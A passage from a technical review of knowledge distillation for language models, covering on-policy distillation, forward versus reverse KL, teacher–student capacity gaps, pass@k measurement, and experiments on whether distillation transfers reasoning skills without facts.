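DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled one, and also scored lower on the other three tests. DeepSeek tried only one recipe for reinforcement learning. Distillation takes little compute once a good teacher exists, but the comparison leaves out the compute used for the teacher, about 147,000 GPU hours including data creation.

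It's hard to tell how much of these scores came from the teacher, because every student started from a pretrained model that may already have had much of the ability in latent form. Reinforcement learning got the 32-billion-parameter model to 47.0% without any traces to imitate, so the base model could probably have learned a good part of what the distilled student can do without a teacher.

Keeping only correct attempts also removes the problems that the teacher never solves, which are the hardest ones. Zhang and colleagues call this the "teacher ceiling". Their teacher, Qwen3-32B, failed all 64 attempts on about 13% of hard AIME 2025 problems. To repair a failed attempt, they find the early point where the teacher's uncertainty jumps most, go back one step, and insert a hint based on the known answer. A teacher that has seen the answer may jump straight to it, so they discard the 20% of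 repaired traces that look most like shortcuts. Students trained with these extra traces did better than students trained with ordinary filtering.

### Mistakes the student never trains on

All of these methods train the student on text it did not generate, but when the student runs by itself, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes.

Suppose a student makes a mistake on one token in a thousand. It would write 5,355 tokens, the average length of DeepSeek's examples, without a mistake only about 0.5% of the time. After its first mistake, it is continuing a text unlike those in its training data, which makes another mistake more likely. This problem is called exposure bias.

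Traces from reasoning models may reduce the problem because they often include the teacher's corrections of its own errors. These give the student some practice in recovering from the teacher's errors, but those may differ from the student's own.

Training a model on fixed text can harm it even when the model wrote the text itself. *On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that Qwen3-32B became worse at following instructions after it was fine-tuned on its own responses. The lab suggests this may be because any finite batch of responses differs slightly from the model's average behaviour. The first update therefore changes the model a little, and after that it is training on text from a slightly different model.

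### Letting the student write

On-policy distillation deals with exposure bias by training the student on its own text. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, adapted it from imitation learning, a field in which a learner acts, an expert labels the situations it gets into, and the learner trains on those labels. For language models the procedure is:

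1. The student writes a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The teacher reads each response and computes its own next-token probabilities at every position, given what the student has written so far.
3. The training program compares the two models' probabilities at every position and adjusts the student's weights to bring them closer.
4. The updated student writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

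As a formula, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\, q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where *D* is some measure of the distance between two distributions, and $y \sim q$ means that the student wrote *y*. During each update the program treats the text as fixed, which keeps training stable and saves computation.

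Thinking Machines Lab gives an example in which a small Qwen model, the student, answers a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because the ice melts, but the student solves it as plain arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities most heavily penalize the tokens that begin this mistaken reasoning. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty, because it follows predictably from the text before it. A reward for correct answers would only have marked the whole attempt as a failure, without showing where the error began.

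Agarwal and colleagues' version, Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), lets the developer choose *D* and mix student-written text with fixed text in any proportion. They distilled a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters into students with 77 million to 800 million parameters. On average, the students' gains from on-policy training were 2.1 times those from older distillation methods on summarization, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic problems.

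The student must produce reasonably good text before it can be trained on its own attempts, because the teacher's predictions of how gibberish continues are of little use. Agarwal and colleagues therefore began with students they had already fine-tuned on the task. A student with random weights would first need another kind of training.

### Forward and reverse KL

The usual choice for *D* is the KL divergence, which has two directions. For teacher probabilities $p_i$ and student probabilities $q_i$ over the possible next tokens,

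$$D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Forward KL weights each disagreement by the teacher's probability, so it penalizes the student for assigning low probability to text the teacher would write. Reverse KL weights each disagreement by the student's probability, so it penalizes the student for writing text the teacher wouldn't.

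Suppose the teacher uses each of two openings for half of its answers, and the student uses the first opening 99.9% of the time. The forward KL is 2.76 and the reverse KL is 0.69. If the teacher and student exchange these frequencies, the two values swap.

A small student usually can't match its teacher everywhere, so the direction of the KL divergence determines which errors remain. *MiniLLM* (2023), another early paper on distilling language models, argues for reverse KL. Under forward KL, a student that spreads its probability to cover everything the teacher might write also gives probability to text the teacher would almost never write, which is often bad. Under reverse KL, the student concentrates on the teacher's most likely outputs.

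Agarwal and colleagues found that moving from forward towards reverse KL made the students' text less varied and often better, though the best choice depended on the task. However, according to *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026), reverse KL makes a student overconfident and removes spread it needs to represent its uncertainty.

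The directions differ most when the student doesn't know something. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.98 while the student gives it 0.001. If *z* is the student's logit for the right answer, and *p* and *q* are the two probabilities of that answer, the slopes are

$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{forward}}}{\partial z} = q - p = 0.001 - 0.98 = -0.979$$

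$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{reverse}}}{\partial z} = q\left(\log\frac{q}{p} - D_{\text{reverse}}\right) = 0.001 \times (-6.89 - 3.90) \approx -0.011$$

Both slopes are negative, so either loss pushes the right answer's logit up, but reverse KL does so about ninety times more weakly. The gap depends on how unlikely the student finds the right answer:

| Student's probability for the right answer | Slope, forward KL | Slope, reverse KL |
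|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.88 | −0.55 |
| 0.001 | −0.979 | −0.011 |
| 0.00001 | −0.980 | −0.00015 |

The slope is small because the formula multiplies everything by *q*, the student's own probability for the right answer. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, say instead that the student is barely penalized for leaving out an answer it considers unlikely. That isn't quite right for this example, where the reverse KL is 3.90, a large loss.

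If a student's sampled answers are wrong in 999 of 1,000 attempts, the teacher's probabilities show that those answers are wrong but help much less in finding the right one. With a full vocabulary, another wrong answer that the student sometimes gives can even gain probability faster than the right answer.

Common training algorithms rescale the slopes, so training isn't ninety times slower. But the push towards an unknown answer is still weak compared with the push at positions where the student already gives the teacher's choice a reasonable probability.

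Forward KL can teach a student to write things it would hardly ever have written, while reverse KL mostly changes how often it does things it already does occasionally. This fits Tang and Yang's finding that on-policy distillation with reverse KL passes on multi-step skills but few facts. Thinking Machines Lab makes a similar point and combines the two methods. It first fine-tunes the student on teacher-written text, which amounts to forward KL, and then uses reverse KL on the student's own text.

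The direction of the KL divergence and who writes the text are separate choices, and Agarwal and colleagues often used forward KL on student-written text. In practice, forward KL tends to go with teacher-written text because it averages over the teacher's choices, so you can estimate it from text the teacher wrote. Reverse KL averages over the student's choices, so you can estimate it from the student's text plus the teacher's probability for each token in it. Forward KL on student-written text needs the teacher's probabilities for many tokens the student didn't write.

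### What it costs, and what the student gains

Thinking Machines Lab uses the cheap estimate of reverse KL. Each token that the student writes receives a reward of

$$\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which is positive if the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does. Ordinary reinforcement learning software can do the rest. The teacher only has to read the text once, which is much faster than writing it, and training can begin before a response is finished.

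The main saving comes from having a reward for every token. Reinforcement learning gives one reward for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens, so it takes many attempts to identify which parts helped.

The lab quotes a comparison by the Qwen team, who trained the same kind of Qwen3 student in two ways after some initial distillation on fixed text:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
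|---|---|---|---|
| Initial distillation only | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Plus on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

In its own experiment, the lab first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 400,000 teacher-written examples, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised this to 70% in about 150 steps. Extrapolation suggests that reaching 70% with more teacher-written text would have taken about 2 million examples. By that estimate, on-policy distillation needed roughly 9 times less computation if the examples already existed, and roughly 30 times less if the teacher still had to write them.

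The lab also reports a saving of 50 to 100 times. It trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used that model to teach a fresh copy of the original, which caught up in under 10 steps instead of 70. A student can quickly learn what its teacher learned through reinforcement learning, but the lab still had to train the teacher first.

In a variation on this experiment, the student trained on 5,120 of its attempts at a single mathematics problem, a question about a limit. Its mathematics still improved broadly, and it came close to the teacher's score on AIME. This may only work when the teacher is a further-trained copy of the student and the student already has most of the ability.

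Researchers disagree about whether on-policy distillation adds capabilities. One test is to give a model many attempts at each problem and count the problems it solves at least once. Tang and Yang cite the Qwen team's finding that on-policy distillation improved this score with 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. This suggests the student could solve problems it couldn't solve before. They also cite studies in which the original model matched or beat the distilled one when both had enough attempts. In those cases, distillation had mostly made the student more reliable at problems it could already solve.

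The method's token-by-token estimate is also surprisingly brittle on very long tasks, according to *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of the paper *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*.

### On-policy distillation in 2026

Developers now often use on-policy distillation to combine models of the same size. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), it is hard to make one model good at everything with reinforcement learning because skills learned in one stage of training get worse during the next. Many companies therefore train a separate expert for each field, such as mathematics or programming, and distill all the experts into one student. The experts usually start as copies of the student's base model, and specializing makes them better teachers without making them larger.

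DeepSeek-V4 was trained this way, by minimizing reverse KL against the experts. The method's name, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, comes from MiMo-V2-Flash. NVIDIA used more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

A model can also learn from another version of itself. The developers of GLM-5 ended its training by distilling from an earlier version to recover abilities that had got worse during training. To train its programming model Composer 2.5, Cursor added a hint about the desired behaviour to the prompt and used the model with the hint to teach the same model without it. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a self-distillation experiment in which a Qwen3.5 student learned to write shorter reasoning while keeping its performance, without any reward for correct answers.

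One Thinking Machines Lab experiment that used an earlier version of the model as the teacher is also relevant to removing capabilities. The lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mix of internal company documents and chat. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then distilled the original Qwen3-8B into the fine-tuned model, using general chat prompts, and the instruction-following score recovered to 83%.

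The student's score on company questions rose to 41% in this last step, even though the teacher had almost no knowledge of the company. The student already had that knowledge before distillation, and the prompts were unlikely to make it write about the company, so the teacher's lack of knowledge didn't carry over. Similarly, distilling a bilingual student from an English-only teacher on English prompts might leave the student's Korean intact. Suppressing the Korean would at least require prompts that get the student to write in Korean, and even then the ability might only be suppressed rather than removed.

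The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Access to the teacher | Who writes the text | Loss | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level distillation | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | Usually people | Forward KL at each token | The student gets no practice at continuing its own mistakes |
| Sequence-level distillation | Text only | Teacher | Cross-entropy on the teacher's text | The same, plus a loss of variety if the text comes from beam search |
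| Training on reasoning traces | Text, including the trace | Teacher | Cross-entropy on trace and answer | Mistakes build up over long traces, and filtering removes the hardest problems |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary, on the student's text | Student | Forward KL at each token | A small student gives probability to text the teacher would rarely write |
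| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | Probability of each token the student wrote | Student | Reverse KL at each token | The student hardly learns answers it considers very unlikely, and becomes less varied |

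## How much of the teacher a student can absorb

Students rarely end up as copies of their teachers, even when nothing about their size or design stands in the way.

### Identical networks that disagree

Accuracy is a poor measure of how much a student has learned from its teacher, because two good networks give the same answer to most questions anyway. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) therefore measured fidelity, the share of inputs on which student and teacher give the same top answer.

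Researchers first distilled a small network for handwritten digits into another of the same design. With enough images in the transfer set, the student's predictions matched the teacher's on more than 99% of the test images. The researchers then tried ResNet-56, a much deeper network, on photographs from 100 classes. The student again had the teacher's exact design, so it could have matched the teacher perfectly by learning the same weights. Yet their predictions matched on fewer than 80% of the test photographs, even with 50,000 synthetic images added to the transfer set.

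A student that agreed less with its teacher was sometimes more accurate. When the transfer set was small, the student was more accurate than its teacher, and it lost this advantage as more data brought the two into closer agreement. But when the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, closer agreement made the student slightly more accurate.

Increasing the student's capacity had very little effect on fidelity. Other network designs, a larger set of photographs and a text task all gave similar results. More varied training images helped a little, raising agreement with a teacher made of five networks to 86% at best.

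The problem was in the training, since students often failed to match the teacher even on the images they had trained on. With heavily altered images, a student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on only 60% of the images it had trained on. Longer training made little difference. A smaller ResNet's agreement on its training images rose from 79% after 300 passes through the data to 83% after 5,000.

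Students did match the teacher closely when they started near its finished weights. Stanton and colleagues started students from a mixture of these weights and random ones. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, the student settled on a poor solution, but at 37.5% it agreed with the teacher nearly 100% of the time. Starting with the teacher's untrained weights didn't help. Those students agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students with an unrelated random start.

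A student that starts from random weights ends up with a different solution from its teacher's, but nobody chooses where the two differ. This is only mildly encouraging for someone who wants a student without one of the teacher's capabilities, because a student whose predictions differ from its teacher's on a fifth of the photographs may still have learned all 100 classes.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

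In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues studied distillation during the pretraining of language models. Their student and teacher models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. A better teacher improved a given student up to a point, but beyond that point, improving the teacher further made the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

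Menon and colleagues had seen the same pattern in image classifiers, where the deepest teachers gave less accurate probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues found that students got worse even as the teacher's loss on real text fell. That loss falls as a teacher's probabilities become more accurate, so inaccurate probabilities can't explain their result. Better teachers were harder to imitate, and the KL divergence between teacher and student grew steadily as the teacher improved. This gap depends on how much data the student gets as well as on size.

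They fitted a formula to these experiments:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1 \tilde{L}_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the student's and teacher's losses on real text, $N_S$ is the student's parameter count, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it is distilled on. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The remaining letters are positive constants.

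The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more data, so a student with unlimited size and data would match its teacher. The two factors in front of that bracket grow as $L_T$ falls. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term of the formula but raises the rest, and the student gets worse once the rise exceeds the fall.

The formula leaves out the teacher's size and training data because they affected the student only through the teacher's loss. The formula's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses. A few students did better than their teachers, which the formula can't predict because it only adds positive terms to $L_T$.

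Busbridge and colleagues used the formula to work out when distillation is worthwhile. With enough data, ordinary training always matches distillation. Below a threshold amount of data, which rises with the student's size, distillation produces a better student for the same student compute, provided that the teacher already exists or has other uses. If you would have to train a teacher just to make one student, training the student directly is a better use of the compute. These results are for loss on English web text, and two models with the same loss can have different abilities.

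On-policy distillation has similar problems. In *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distilled two mathematics teachers, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion, into a student with 1.5 billion. The higher-scoring teacher produced the better student in only 3.8% of their comparisons. The smaller teacher was a further-trained copy of the student, though, so its similarity to the student may have mattered more than its size.

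Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, found a possible reason why large teachers can do badly. They checked how teachers scored the final answers in a student's responses. Right answers should get positive scores and wrong ones negative scores, but a teacher with 4 billion parameters got the sign wrong 30.6% of the time, and one with 235 billion did so 50.6% of the time. The larger teacher gave negative scores to nearly all answers, right or wrong, probably because the student's writing was so unlike its own.

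The student's size matters too. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), students with 4 billion parameters reached 92% of their teacher's accuracy, but those with 0.6 billion reached only 55%.

### Small students and long reasoning traces

Long reasoning traces can also be too much for a small student. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned models of many sizes on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One 32-billion-parameter teacher wrote long traces in which it reflected on its own work, and another of the same size wrote short ones. The students' average scores on five mathematics benchmarks were as follows:

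| Qwen2.5 student | Long traces | Short traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Llama students with up to 3 billion parameters also did better after training on short traces, while those with 8 billion or more did better after training on long ones. Some of these differences are probably noise. For example, AIME has only 30 problems, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student solved one after training on long traces and three after training on short ones. The seven-point gap at 1.5 billion parameters is less likely to be noise.

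Li and colleagues suspect that small models know too little about the subject to follow a long trace, because the gap was much smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics. They also found that training on long traces mostly changed the probabilities of words such as "wait" and "but". A small student may therefore pick up the style of long reasoning more easily than its content.

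They addressed this by mixing the data. With one long trace for every four short ones, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. Mixing solutions from a large and a small teacher in the same proportion worked about as well.

More data may also help. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student did well on AIME after training on long traces, but it had about a hundred times as many examples. So small models can probably learn from long traces, but inefficiently.

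### Pass@k

A student that scores higher after distillation may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model solves a problem in a fraction *p* of its attempts, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

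and its score on a benchmark is the average over the problems.

Suppose a benchmark has two problems, A and B, and a model undergoes one of two kinds of training:

| Model | Solves A | Solves B | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% of attempts | 1% | 15.5% | 73.7% |
| After narrowing | 60% | 0.2% | 30.1% | 56.0% |
| After broadening | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 98.1% |

Narrowing nearly doubles the ordinary score but makes the model less likely to solve B in 64 attempts. Broadening raises pass@64 by 24 points, even though the original model could already solve both problems. Pass@64 can therefore rise just because the model more often solves problems it could already solve occasionally.

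*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes a stricter test: training expands a model's capability only if the model can then solve a problem it couldn't have solved before in any number of attempts. Taken literally, no model can pass this test, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so any model will eventually write any solution (unless the software excludes unlikely tokens). In practice, researchers treat a problem as beyond the original model if it fails in a thousand attempts.

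### New capability or easier access

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, made the most careful count so far of the problems a student could solve only after distillation. They distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter student from two different teachers and gave each model 256 attempts at every AIME problem from 2024 to 2026. With one of the teachers, the student's average accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. Whenever a distilled student solved a problem that the original student hadn't, they gave the original 768 more attempts. They also read the solutions to exclude correct answers reached by invalid reasoning.

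In the end, no problem was solved only by a distilled student. The original model solved 73 problems, and the distilled students solved 65 and 63. Those totals exaggerate the original's lead, because only the original got extra attempts. Both teachers were versions of the original model improved by reinforcement learning, so they may have had little new to teach it.

Cui and colleagues view the teacher as reinforcing some of the things the student already does. This would explain why a student they studied learned to write endless, repetitive text. Of its responses, 99.4% hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive, although the teacher's own responses were never severely repetitive. The teacher gave high scores to the student's repetitive text, perhaps because repetition is easy to predict. Leaving out responses that hit the limit during training reduced the problem.

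Other counts mostly show the same pattern. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the original model caught up with the distilled one by 1,024 attempts. In *Solving Without Stopping*, problems that the original student had never solved made up 23% to 60% of the benchmarks but contributed at most an eighth of the improvement. Still, in the best case, the distilled student solved these problems in 18% of its attempts.

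Ding and Zhang trained a student without a teacher. They applied the same penalty to each of the 20% of tokens that the student had considered least likely, and this worked about as well on AIME 2024 as on-policy distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher. A version with larger penalties where the student was less certain reached 50.0%, compared with 35.1% for distillation. They conclude that on-policy distillation works largely by suppressing unlikely tokens.

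Their student may be a special case, however. It was a Qwen3 model that can reason at length, with that mode switched off. Its responses grew to about 12,000 tokens during training, so it may mostly have been recovering an ability it already had. A student without that ability might need the teacher much more.

The usual evidence that distillation adds something new is the Qwen team's finding that on-policy distillation raised pass@64 and reinforcement learning didn't. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the teachers had 32 billion and 235 billion parameters and the students at most 30 billion, so these teachers probably had more to teach their students than Cui's did. But broadening could also explain the higher pass@64, since Ding and Zhang's method more than doubled pass@32 without a teacher. A rise in pass@k therefore doesn't show that anything came from the teacher.

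Ge and colleagues found that how much a student can absorb depends on the subject. They trained eight student-teacher pairs on two datasets each. In programming and factual question answering, distillation still improved the students' scores at the largest number of attempts on every benchmark, and on one programming test the gain grew from 2.3 points with one attempt to 18.8 with 512. In mathematics, distillation improved scores with one attempt but lowered them with the largest number in 22 of 32 cases. One student gained 7.8 points on AIME 2024 with one attempt but lost 16.7 with 1,024.

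They also showed that such a loss is possible even when the teacher is better at every problem. In their example, the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 and two wrong answers 0.899 and 0.1, while the teacher gives the same answers 0.002, 0.997 and 0.001. Training with reverse KL mainly moves the student's probability from the second wrong answer to the first. One training step lowers the student's probability for the right answer from 0.00100 to 0.00097, although the teacher gives that answer twice the probability the student initially did.

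Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, argue that the teacher must have capabilities the student lacks. In their experiments, a larger teacher made with the same training recipe as the student taught it little, but taught it much more after the teacher had undergone reinforcement learning. This shows that the teacher matters, which is hard to reconcile with Ding and Zhang's conclusion. It doesn't show that the student gained abilities that were out of its reach. Another result suggests that it didn't, because training only on tokens that both models already ranked among the most likely worked as well as training on the student's full list of likely tokens.

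The best evidence that distillation can give students a new capability comes from an artificial task. Tang and Yang started with students that could almost never carry out a certain kind of seven-step calculation. After distillation, the students solved 88% of such problems within 32 attempts, including problems with arrangements of steps that they hadn't seen in training.

The two views may be closer than they look. If a student gets each of seven steps right 40% of the time, it gets all seven right in only 0.16% of attempts. Raising each step to 97% brings this to 81%. The training only raised the probability of tokens the student already wrote fairly often, but the student almost never produced the complete solution before. Whether to call this a new capability is partly a matter of definition. On-policy distillation with reverse KL does struggle to add a single step that the student almost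 never takes, as *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) confirms.

Training on teacher-written traces is less restricted, and it seems both to teach the student new behavior and to strengthen behavior it already had. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared how likely each sentence in distilled models' responses was under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. More than 70% of sentences were either much more likely under the teacher than under the original student, or about equally likely under both and made more or less likely by distillation. Sentences typical of the teacher were more common early in a response. In the smaller models, sentences from the second group that distillation had made more likely were more common in wrong answers than in right ones, so strengthening existing behavior doesn't always improve the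 student.

On-policy distillation can also remove abilities. Li, Zuo and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter student that reinforcement learning had made better at mathematics, and used the model from before that training as the teacher. The student lost almost all of its improvement. A 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family had the same effect, despite scoring slightly higher than the student. This student was using the affected skill throughout the distillation, unlike Thinking Machines Lab's student, which kept its knowledge of company documents. But if reinforcement learning had mainly made existing abilities easier to reach, distillation may only have made them harder to reach again, and a little further training might restore them.

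## Whether reasoning can pass without facts

Most hard questions require both facts and reasoning, so a higher score after distillation doesn't show which of the two a student got from its teacher. The difference matters to anyone who wants a student that reasons well but knows nothing about a dangerous subject.

### Random tables as facts

Tang and Yang built artificial tasks that separate reasoning from facts. A "fact" in their experiments is a table that assigns a random digit to each of the 100 possible pairs of digits. A model can't work out one entry from the others, so it has to memorize them all. To apply a table to two four-digit numbers, the model looks up the pair of first digits, then the pair of second digits, and so on. With one of the tables, 1234 and 5678 give 9025. The prompt names the table but doesn't show it.

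The skill is combining several of these lookups. In a chain, every step uses the result of the previous step. In a tree, the model has to work out separate branches and then combine their results. If $\circ_1$ means applying table 1, a three-step chain and a three-step tree look like this:

$$\text{chain: } ((a \circ_1 b)\circ_2 c)\circ_3 d \qquad\qquad \text{tree: } (a\circ_1 b)\circ_3(c\circ_2 d)$$

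The actual problems had seven steps, and the models wrote down the result of each one. Chains and trees use the same tables, so a model that solves chains but not trees has the facts and lacks only the skill of solving trees.

Tang and Yang first taught a student 20 tables and how to solve chains. It could solve hardly any trees and had learned nothing about five other tables. They then made four teachers from copies of this student. One learned the five new tables, one learned to solve trees, one learned both, and a control got no further training. Finally, they distilled each teacher on-policy into a fresh copy of the student, using reverse KL on 20,000 prompts. They ran the whole experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B.

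The teachers scored close to 100% on whatever they had learned. The students' average scores were much less even:

| What the teacher had learned | Test | Student | Student of the control teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving trees | Trees of unseen shapes | 79.10% | 0.72% |
| Five new tables | One lookup in a new table | 13.12% | 0.03% |

The tree shapes in this test were new to both the teacher and the students, so the students had learned a general way to solve trees. When the teacher had learned both the skill and the tables, its students acquired only the skill. More attempts hardly helped with the tables, and with 32 attempts the students still got only 15.74% of the lookups right.

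The students probably learned more than the 13% suggests, because an answer counts only if all four digits are right. Qwen3-4B got 10.95% of these answers right. If every digit were equally likely to be correct, it would have gotten about 58% of individual digits right, compared with 10% from guessing. In one example, the student wrote 0135 when the answer was 8135. So reverse KL seems to pass on a good part of each table, which is not enough to be useful here but is more than a developer who needs to keep facts out could accept.

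### Which part of the method blocks facts

The standard method trains the student with reverse KL on text that the student writes. Tang and Yang tested the two choices separately on two of the models and found that the transfer of facts depended mainly on the KL direction. On student-written text, switching from reverse to forward KL raised the score on new tables from 32.95% to 94.10% in Gemma-2-2B, and from 10.95% to 54.10% in Qwen3-4B. On teacher-written text, forward KL gave almost the same results, 93.00% and 54.05%. This is expected from the slopes of the two losses, since reverse KL barely pushes a student towards an answer to which it assigns very low probability.

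For trees, the direction of the KL divergence hardly mattered. Qwen3-4B solved 76.8% of unseen trees after training with reverse KL on its own text, and 76.4% with forward KL. Training on student-written text made correct solutions more likely in every comparison and raised accuracy in three out of four.

A loss can also mix forward and reverse KL, but only some mixtures transfer facts. ToDi, which weights the two separately for each token in the vocabulary, brought Qwen3-4B to 64.3% on the new tables and 86.4% on trees, better than either direction alone. Two other mixtures reached only 9.1% and 13.7% on the tables.

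Tang and Yang also compared the directions in which the weights changed, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between learning tables and learning trees was only 0.004 to 0.046, compared with 0.64 to 0.82 between learning trees with forward KL and learning them with reverse KL. In Qwen3-4B, learning tables mostly changed the last layers, while learning trees changed the early and middle layers more.

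This near-zero similarity doesn't show that a network stores facts and skills in separate places, or that anyone could remove one and keep the other. Two unrelated changes to millions of weights are almost always close to perpendicular, so you would expect a similarity near zero for any two tasks with little in common.

### The same test on real questions

The researchers then tried the standard method on real questions, with a version of Qwen3-4B as the student. One teacher trained on 809 questions about facts from 2026, which are too recent to be in Qwen3's pretraining data, and answered 84.55% of them correctly. After distillation on the same questions, the student's score fell from 11.25% to 9.64%. Another teacher trained on competition mathematics and scored 43.78% on 201 problems it hadn't seen. Its student improved from 17.41% to 23.88%.

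The result for facts is clear, because the student practised on the test questions themselves and still learned nothing measurable. The result for mathematics is less certain. The student solved 48 problems, up from 35, closing about a quarter of the gap to its teacher. But the student trained by the facts teacher also solved four more mathematics problems than before, so some of the improvement may be noise. Tang and Yang didn't test whether forward KL would have taught the facts from 2026.

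The experiments have other limits. Each ran with only one random seed. All the training used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Each teacher was a copy of the student that had been trained further, so it resembled the student more than most teachers do.

The artificial facts and skill also differ in size. Five random tables contain 500 arbitrary digits, while solving trees takes a procedure that could be described in a few lines. Facts may therefore be harder to pass on under any loss. Even with forward KL, Qwen3-4B did better on trees than on tables.

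### Facts the teacher isn't sure of

Forward KL can also favour reasoning over facts if the teacher is unsure of the facts. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) studies mid-training, a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning in which a model continues to train on next-token prediction, but with less text, chosen more carefully.

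The students were models with 1 billion parameters, distilled from larger models. Some started from random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens, as in pretraining. Others had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and then trained on another 60 billion. Both groups used the same mix of text, so the mix can't explain any difference between them.

In pretraining, a moderate amount of forward KL improved both reasoning and factual recall compared with ordinary training on the text. In mid-training, it improved reasoning but made students slower to learn facts, and no setting the researchers tried avoided this. The averages below are for mid-training with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The forward and reverse KL students were trained with equal weight on the KL loss and the ordinary loss.

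| Mid-training method | Reasoning | Recalling facts | Multiple-choice knowledge and common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 26.1 | 30.3 | 41.3 |
| Forward KL | 36.1 | 29.0 | 47.0 |
| Reverse KL | 38.8 | 28.5 | 47.7 |
| Switch Distillation | 44.7 | 29.3 | 49.3 |

He and colleagues traced this to the teacher's confidence. Teachers were much more certain about the next token in mathematics and instructions than in general web text. Students first learned the facts that the teacher was sure of. By the end of pretraining, a student had learned 67% of the fifth of facts the teacher was most certain about, but only 5% of the fifth it was least certain about, so most of the facts left for mid-training were ones the teacher was unsure of. For the least certain of these, distillation pushed the student towards the right token only about half as strongly as training on the text alone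 would have.

Switch Distillation, the proposed remedy, uses reverse KL on the 20% of tokens where the teacher's predictions are most certain and ordinary training on the rest. It kept nearly all the factual recall and gave the best reasoning scores. After instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, students trained this way recalled facts slightly better than students trained without distillation.

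Mid-training distillation does very little to keep facts out of the student models. Recall fell by less than two points, and the students got better at multiple-choice questions about the same kind of general knowledge, perhaps because reasoning helps to rule out wrong options. The training text still contained the facts, so the students could learn them from it.

### Facts in the teacher's prompt

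*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Tang and Yang, because its method teaches facts very well through on-policy distillation. The same model serves as teacher and student, but only the teacher's prompt includes extra material, such as a worked answer to the question. Cursor used hints in a similar way for Composer 2.5.

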